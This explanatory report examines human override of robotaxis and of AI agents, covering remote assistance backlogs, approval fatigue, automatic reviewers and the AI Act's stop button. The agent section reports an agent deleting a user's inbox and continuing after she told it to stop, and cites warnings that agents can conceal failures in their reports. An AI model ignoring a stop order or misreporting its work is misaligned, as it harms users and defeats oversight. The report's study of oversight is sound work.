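A robotaxi has no driver to answer a takeover request, so when its software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car sends a request to a person in a support centre. That person can usually reply to a single car within seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested help at about the same time that the company's staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

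### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance, so it is a takeover.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff drive the vehicles or only advise them. Six answered that their staff only advise. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Tesla lets its staff drive as a last resort, but they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

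At Waymo, the car sends a specific request, and software assigns it to an agent with the right certification. The agent answers, the car follows or rejects the advice, and the agent becomes available to another car. Agents don't watch any particular car between requests. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

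### What the assistant can see

Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects, and can see its planned next move. Motional's staff can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin, and the car sends them a plan to approve or change. This is enough to decide which side of some cones to pass, but staff at both companies depend on the car's own sensors. If a parked lorry hides a cyclist from the car's cameras, staff can't see the cyclist either, and they can't move to look around the lorry.

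The picture also reaches remote assistants slightly late. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives worst-case delays of 333 milliseconds for Zoox and 500 milliseconds for May Mobility. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

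A half-second delay matters a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, because at 35 mph the car travels almost 8 metres in that time. The delay matters much less to an agent advising a stationary car, provided that the car checks the advice against its current sensor data. A two-minute wait for an agent is 1,200 times as long as the extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines that Markey's office emphasises.

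If the connection fails completely, Waymo's and Motional's cars are designed to find a safe place to stop without help, a response known as a minimal risk manoeuvre. This works best when the failure affects one car on a quiet street, but if it affects a whole district, many cars need somewhere to stop at once.

### The power cut in San Francisco

A substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car may first ask a person to confirm that it should go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog.

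*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, instead describes more than 1,500 stalled cars. The stoppage figure is more believable, because one car can stall several times, and 1,500 separate cars would be about half of Waymo's fleet, which is spread across six cities. If all the stoppages happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five signals crossed.

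The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car out of their way. City dispatchers made 31 calls to this hotline during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars. The power cut therefore stranded the cars and also obstructed the main way for people at the scene to get them moved.

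Mobile phone networks also failed in the power cut, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for an agent and how many couldn't reach one. A test of the support centre would have to separate the two groups, since extra agents can't help a car with no signal.

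Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate completely, because the cars' software determined how often they asked for help, and one of Waymo's first remedies was to change it. The jams also raise the question of where a car may wait. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that they show why the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the safe state a car should reach by itself, needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company might count a car that has paused in the middle of a junction as safely stopped.

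### How a backlog builds up

Waymo doesn't publish how many requests its agents receive, but an invented example shows how quickly a support centre can fall behind. Suppose that 10 agents support 3,000 cars and need 30 seconds per request on average, so that together they can answer 20 requests a minute. Each car normally asks for help about once every 250 minutes, which makes 12 requests a minute across the fleet. If requests arrive at random and answering times follow an exponential distribution, the standard formula for such queues gives these waits:

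| Requests per minute | Share of agents' time in use | Average wait before an agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 0.8 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 50 seconds |
| 30 | 100%, with a growing backlog | About 15 minutes for a car that asks after half an hour |

Once requests exceed 20 a minute, the backlog grows by the difference. At 30 a minute it grows by 10 every minute, so about 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. (In practice it would grow somewhat more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send another request.) If demand then falls to 12 a minute, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 8 a minute and need almost 38 minutes to clear it.

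This surge requires each car to ask for help only two and a half times as often as usual, which would hardly stand out in a trial with a single car. On an ordinary afternoon, one car approaching a dark traffic signal would ask for confirmation, get an answer in about half a minute and drive on. A thousand such trials on different days could all succeed without showing the company what happens when hundreds of cars reach dark signals on the same evening.

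Random variation in the number of calls would not reveal the problem either. If the cars called independently, an average half-hour would bring 360 requests, and the number would seldom fall outside the range from 320 to 400. The surge brings 900 requests, which only a shared cause such as a power cut can produce, so testers have to simulate that cause.

A shared cause can also slow the agents down. Traffic at a gridlocked junction is harder to judge, and if each answer took 45 seconds instead of 30, the 10 agents could handle only about 13 requests a minute, barely more than they handle on a normal day. Cars may also resolve fewer requests on their own. On a normal day the problem often clears up before an agent replies, but a traffic signal that has lost power will still be out.

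The company can respond by adding agents or reducing requests. The invented centre would need 17 agents to handle 30 requests a minute if they were busy 90% of the time, and the extra seven would have to start within minutes. Waymo told the city hearing in March 2026 that it could add agents as demand rose and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but wouldn't say by how much. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

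Waymo's other main change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Preventing requests is probably the most dependable remedy, because it doesn't depend on bringing in extra staff during a blackout. But it also removes a human check. Waymo would have to measure both how long cars wait and how often they cross when they shouldn't, because a car that never requested help would have a short waiting time even if it crossed unsafely.

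As a further safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, and can put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Transferring requests helps when one centre has a fire drill, but much less if the same storm or power cut has made the other centre busy too.

It is hard to tell whether Waymo's changes have worked. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that gridlock on 4 July 2026 again led to Waymo cars being towed in San Francisco, but doesn't say whether a backlog of requests was involved.

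### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent answered its query incorrectly. More agents would not have prevented this, because the answer was wrong rather than late. The bus was picking up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to do so. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, but there were no crashes.

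This sequence comes from the NTSB's preliminary account, which gives no probable cause and doesn't explain the agent's answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems very likely, because the agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. Even an image several seconds old should have shown them if the cameras had a clear view. A poor view, a hurried look or the sight of other drivers passing the bus seems at least as plausible.

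All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but his office took the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path through a parked car, for example, the robotaxi's sensors can detect the obstacle and the software can refuse. In Austin, the car asked about something its own software had not settled, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer of "No". Testers could check this on a closed course by having agents deliberately give wrong answers and counting how many the car follows.

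The wider investigation concerns Waymo's software as well as its agents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened it in October 2025 after a report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December Waymo filed a recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), acknowledging that cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November, almost two months before the agent's wrong answer in Austin.

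In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether that update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That does not establish that the update failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, including whether remote agents contributed. The cause matters because an update that makes cars wait for a bus would not correct an agent who tells them the signals are off.

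### Collisions with a remote operator driving

Tesla has reported three collisions to NHTSA that happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek (2026) describes the first two, and Walford gives details of the third:

- In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In Austin in January 2026, an operator took control of a stopped car and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.
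- In Houston, in a case reported in July 2026, a car had stopped on a dead-end road. The operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

These descriptions come from Tesla, not from an NHTSA investigation. A copy of the January record, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists damage to a wing and a tyre and no reported injuries. The car was carrying a safety monitor but no passengers.

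The 10 mph speed limit probably kept the damage small, but these operators drove stationary or stuck cars into fixed objects, which suggests they had trouble judging the space around the car. The reports don't establish whether the cause was the camera view, the delay or the operator's skill. To find out, Tesla could have the same operators repeat the manoeuvre from the driver's seat, then remotely with a good connection, and then with a poor one.

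Tesla hasn't published how many times its remote operators have taken over driving, so the three collisions during remote driving don't give an error rate. Three collisions in 300 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, while three in 30,000 would be 0.01%.

Counting the collisions was difficult until recently. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered the driver type as remote, so a search of that field alone would have missed the two earlier collisions. Those became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

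### When the car doesn't ask

Remote assistance can help only if the car detects that it needs help. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in one incident, a car tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police zigzag across the lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide and issued a recall that covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

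A police officer who waves a car to a stop is overriding it from outside. If the car doesn't recognise the signal, nothing prompts it to contact an agent, so the override fails while the support centre appears to be working perfectly. Response times for remote assistance leave out these cases.

### What companies and regulators publish

The letters to Markey contain a good deal about hiring, training and breaks, but much less about how well remote assistance works.

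| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Typical network delays at several companies, and Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" | Waymo's slowest answers, and how long its cars blocked traffic in the power cut |
| Staffing | About 70 Waymo agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars | How many more agents Waymo can add in a surge, and how soon |
| Demand | Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen | The number of requests per mile or per trip at any of the seven companies |
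| Errors | How some companies audit their agents | The share of answers that are wrong |
| Drills | Waymo's training with replays of real events | Results of any exercise in which many cars call at once |

Waymo has 70 agents on duty at any one time, so it must employ several times as many to cover every hour of the week. The service provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips per hour for each agent on duty. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer up to 3.5 requests per trip. The public figures are therefore consistent with anything from almost no requests for help to several on every trip.

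Waymo made a fair point when it told Markey that the number of requests isn't material to understanding how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. But the number is essential for judging whether a support centre can cope with a surge, and the requests that the cars can't resolve fill the queue.

The companies could calculate many of the missing error rates from their own records. Waymo logs every interaction, measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. With these data, a company could check whether agents make more mistakes late in a shift or when the queue is long. It could also be informative to compare Aurora, whose staff work 12-hour shifts, with May Mobility, whose staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes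 worked. Someone who has confirmed a hundred dark junctions may look less carefully at the next one, much as people who approve the actions of AI agents get approval fatigue.

Waymo also had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025, the same year that the power cut overwhelmed its agents. The auditors visited a support centre and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's recommended practice. Such an audit can show that agents receive the right training, but it doesn't measure how often they answer correctly.

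The US has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA's crash reports can record that a remote person was driving, but a remote agent's wrong answer can easily go unnoticed if it causes no crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the Austin case partly because the school bus carried cameras. Since July 2026, California has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. That is far shorter than 53 minutes, but the rule covers people who phone the company, not cars waiting for an agent.

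The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and network delay, and require companies to report on their operations. A limit on network delay would not have reduced the backlog in San Francisco, and the agent in the Austin case already worked in the United States. Reporting could help more if it covered the slowest answers and the wrong answers as well as averages.

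## Approving and stopping AI agents

An AI agent can run dozens of commands to complete one task, and its user is often the only person who can stop a bad one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text that the agent interpreted, and nothing enforced them. A dependable override needs software outside the agent that can hold back a command or end the program.

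### Four ways to override an agent

In approval, a common form of override, the agent proposes an action, the surrounding software pauses it, and it goes ahead only if the user agrees. Some toolkits also let the user edit the action first, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report on managing agent risks accompanies the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of AI safety research priorities. The agent waits for an answer, so the user can't normally run out of time, and P<sub>t</sub> in the nuclear formula is close to zero. Override reliability therefore depends almost entirely on whether the user makes the right decision.

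A user can interrupt an agent in the middle of a run, redirect it and let it continue. A command that deletes a folder may finish in less than a second, so the user has to tell from earlier steps what the agent is about to do. Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. Pausing a process takes the least, controlling it in small steps takes more, and changing the data or rules it uses takes the most.

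Users can also take over and finish the task themselves. To do this safely, they need to know what the agent has already changed, which gets harder the longer it has been running.

The last resort is to shut the agent down. That ends the program but doesn't restore deleted files, and other agents that it started may keep running. An abrupt stop can also do damage, for example if the agent was halfway through converting a database. Bengio and colleagues therefore count reversing an agent's actions as part of interruptibility, and they make whoever controls the computing environment responsible for it. They also describe an IBM framework that first slows the agent down, then cuts it off from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, shuts it down permanently.

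### What the user has to go on

The user of an agent relies on a log, a summary and the text of the permission request, as a pilot relies on instruments. Sensing is degraded when the user's sources are incomplete or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. A user who relies on such a report is in much the same position as the Halden crews whose display showed a leaking valve as closed.

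Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous command. Human reviewers often see explanations, so a test with people should include some plausible but false ones.

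Permission requests can also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Since all 290 reports involve damage, they can't show how often user review fails.

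For an agent's user, the repeated interventions are permission requests, sometimes hundreds in one session. Most appear because a command belongs to a category that requires permission, not because anything is wrong, so they work much like false alarms. They are also ambiguous, because a harmless command and a destructive one can produce similar requests. Reassuring signals can be misleading too, as when faulty code passes its tests.

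### An approval gate with no human reviewer

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, placed a layer of software between an AI agent and the simulated robot it controls, an arm on a mobile base. Every request must pass through this layer, which checks whether the rules allow the action and whether a person must approve it.

In a test of the human override, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without, in a space that the robot shared with people. The software blocked every unapproved request when the approval gate was in place, but all of them went ahead without it.

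The simulation drew the approvals at random instead of having people review the requests. Qin and colleagues state that they were testing the gate, and they leave the quality of human judgment to a future user study.

The result does show that unapproved requests could not bypass the gate, the protection that the researcher whose emails disappeared lacked. But the gate would score 100% however bad the reviewer was. If the agent makes 100 dangerous requests and the reviewer approves 90 of them, the gate gets a perfect score for blocking the other 10, while the robot carries out 90 dangerous actions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which this score doesn't measure.

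The test also covered only approval in advance. The design lets a person interrupt the robot or take direct control, but Qin and colleagues report no trial of either. They still present the whole interface, including takeover and forced stop, as the technical basis for meeting the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

Their figures for problems that begin after approval are more worrying. The software's monitor missed 38.7% of the rule violations that the researchers introduced while an action was under way. It missed about 75% of those in which a person came too close to the robot, largely because it ignores that signal in settings where people aren't expected. A supervisor who relied on the monitor for warnings could respond to at most 61.3% of the violations, however alert they were.

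### High approval rates and inattention

It is harder to establish whether real users refuse the right requests. Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company argues that the high rate suggests many users are approving reflexively, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

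If most requests are safe, a careful user should approve nearly all of them. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% and someone who never reads the requests would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. Users who approved 97% would refuse about 30 times as many requests as there were dangerous ones, and could still approve the dangerous ones.

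Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. This is good evidence that they don't approve everything automatically. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic report. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% for users who have reached 750 sessions. Fatigue may be one reason, but Claude Code asks for approval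 by default, so some of these users may just be adjusting it to their preferences, as Anthropic points out in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Bengio and colleagues interpret this as oversight changing form with experience, not disappearing. That may be right, but users who have turned off approvals can't refuse a command, so interrupting is the main way left to object. These rates also give equal weight to interruptions that change the wording on a button and those that prevent a deletion.

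### Planting a dangerous request

To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests the user should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous.

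Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous request. Each tester received one such request, without warning, so the study measured first reactions to a surprise in far more people than the experiments with pilots and drivers did. The sample is large enough to put the true refusal rate for similar people between about 12% and 16%.

It is less clear how well the result applies to people working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

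The study contains some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would account for only a small part of the misses. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few requests. If they had stayed that alert throughout, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands overall instead of 13.6%.

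The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused only 6. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others. The commands that the automatic reviewer missed were probably also harder for people to recognise, so adding a human check after an automatic one helps less than the human's overall success rate suggests.

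Anthropic introduced automatic review as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. When the software blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, the program ends instead, much as a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Fewer requests reach the user, and those that do are more likely to matter, but the user may not have looked at the work for an hour. The user is then in a similar position to a Level 3 driver, and Anthropic gives no figures for how well users cope.

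The software also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. An engineer responsible for such a system may do much better than a paid tester, but we can't tell from the study.

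### Requests that are harder to judge

Yan studied actions that were more open to argument than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, which had a clear right answer. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

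One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They let through 94.1% of the actions the task required and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond it. Approval of these extra actions ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. People who clicked without reading would have approved both about equally often. Some participants probably thought the phone call was a good idea, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

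Yan's other two groups received fewer requests but were no stricter. In the second group, an AI model screened the actions and sent 10 to people for review, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People approved those 7 actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received about 11 requests each. When the agent asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Having written rules, they may have felt that the system was already protecting them, though the study didn't test this.

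Fatigue is hard to square with these results, since the group that received the most requests refused the largest share of them. But the study took only about 11 minutes, too short to tire anyone much, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately. The results suggest that the number of requests isn't the only thing that matters, but they are weaker evidence that fatigue doesn't matter.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a signal wrongly suggests that all is well. Each of 36 programmers did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

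The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are therefore cannot replace testing them with planted errors. Skill affected the success rate, which was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents did not.

Two other tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly. The evidence is thin because the 11 cases came from six people. The study's overall totals also imply one more fixed defect than these two groups include. If it belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double from 9% to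 18%.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their results at the midpoint. As with drivers who take over repeatedly, the average overstates how prepared people are for a first encounter.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A program called a guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard sends the rest to a reviewer, which Turan calls escalation. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

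r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula has no term for rest. A robotaxi support centre that gets too many requests falls behind, whereas this reviewer keeps up but gets careless.

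Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which counted as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Above an escalation rate of 64% or 72%, escalating more actions makes the system less safe. The extra actions have the lowest risk scores, so they are more often harmless, and reviewing them leaves reviewers less attention for the dangerous ones.

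This holds only if the guard can tell risky actions from safe ones to some extent. If its scores were random, escalating everything would be the best policy in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while automatic approval catches none. The safest number of requests is also well above the reviewer's capacity. It is about 80 for a reviewer with a capacity of 10, so a designer shouldn't treat capacity as a limit on how many to send.

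The calculation uses no human data. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and was the only person who labelled the actions. The three "reviewers" whose disagreement Turan measured were a language model playing different roles. Turan acknowledges all this and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the curve.

Results from Anthropic's testers show roughly how far off the assumed numbers may be. The testers' success rate fell from about 17% to 5%, so even early in a session they did worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer. The direction of the change supports the model, but with reviewers this weak, the number of requests matters less than whether software can refuse the worst actions by itself. Turan's guard can't do that because it can only allow or escalate actions.

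### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

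These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, so it would normally apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that helps a programmer write code.

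Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that lawmakers have described a device for stopping AI systems but neglected the arrangements for using it. The Act leaves open who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Suppose an employee sees a company's agent sending files to an unfamiliar address. This could be a leak or a routine transfer to the firm that handles the payroll. Article 14 requires a way to stop the agent, but doesn't settle whether this employee may use it on suspicion alone.

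In Perez's simplest example, a man fell on an escalator in Massachusetts and his shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to press it. He died ten days later.

The Act can be defended on the ground that it covers many kinds of system, and one rule about who may stop them would suit some of them badly. Technical standards and companies' own procedures can supply the details, but Perez finds little such detail in other AI rules. Of 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

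Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of harm involving AI, and the models classified roughly 80% as having no stop. Where someone could have stopped an agent but nobody did, mostly the technical means were missing, not the legal authority. Perez's own data therefore suggest that, for agents, building a working stop is at least as urgent as deciding who may use it.

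Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so a company might try to satisfy it with a gate test like the one by Qin and colleagues, which involved no human judgment. But the Act requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, which gives regulators good grounds to ask for trials with human reviewers.

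## How to build the three stresses into a test

A regulator who asks for trials with human operators still has to decide what those trials should contain. The cases so far suggest a procedure that would suit a cockpit, a car or an AI agent, with different details for each:

1. State the claim as a probability of success, with a deadline and the conditions it covers.
2. List the conditions in which people will have to override the system, and estimate how often each occurs.
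3. Cause sensor faults at their source.
4. Decide how often each operator will intervene, how far apart, and with how much rest.
5. Set the shares of alerts that are false, missing or conflicting.
6. Recruit people who resemble the real operators, and train them the same way.
7. Fix the success criterion before the first trial.
8. Check that the operators felt the stress.

The nuclear industry probably comes closest to this already. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing control room programmes, covers most of these steps in some form.

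### A claim that a test could refute

"The driver can take over if a camera fails" is too vague to test. A trial could disprove a more specific claim, such as "When mud blocks the front camera at 100 km/h, at least 95% of drivers who are reading a book will have the car under control in its lane within 8 seconds of the first cue."

According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a reliability assessment has to specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure, because users differ in both. For example, a driver who only needs the car to stop could judge a takeover differently from one who needs it to stay out of the next lane.

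The burden of proof also matters. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel assume at the start that performance is unacceptable, so the company has to show otherwise. By this standard, a company that tests five crews and finds no significant evidence of a problem has not yet shown that performance is acceptable. If performance were assumed to be acceptable, the company would pass, and a smaller test would be easier to pass.

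### Causing the fault at its source

Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer in their simulator but left out the false sensor reading and the other alerts it causes. A water tank example from the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) illustrates more simply why this makes a test too easy. A display shows the tank's water level, the flow in and the flow out. Only the level and the flow out have sensors, and a computer calculates the flow in from how quickly the level changes.

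If the level sensor drifts upwards, the computer also shows more water flowing in. The readings are wrong but agree with each other, so the operator sees a tank filling up. If a tester imitates the fault by changing only the level on the screen, the level rises while the two flows stay equal. This impossible combination is a clue that the real fault would not provide, and an attentive operator will suspect the sensor.

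A third sensor, on the inlet pipe, would supply that clue in real life. The NRC describes an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which four groups of 11 students ran a simulated pasteurizer and tried to tell sensor faults from process faults. In three of the groups, fewer than half the diagnoses were correct. The exception was the group with both the full set of sensors and a graphical display of how the readings were related.

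Engineers should introduce the fault before the signal branches off to the displays, alarms and automation, so that the side effects are realistic. They can then run the scenario without an operator and record every reading and alert that changes. For the car, putting mud on the camera is the most realistic method. Injecting a false signal in the software is safer and easier to repeat, but engineers have to check that the car reacts to it as it does to the mud.

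Whether a broken sensor misleads the operator also depends on the value it shows. If the level in a tank really is falling, a sensor stuck on "low" happens to be right, while one stuck in the normal range hides the problem. The NRC works through eight such cases for the pressurizer, the vessel that controls pressure in a reactor. The operator reaches the right conclusion in four of them, including two with a broken sensor. A tester who breaks sensors at random will therefore include some faults that don't mislead the operator.

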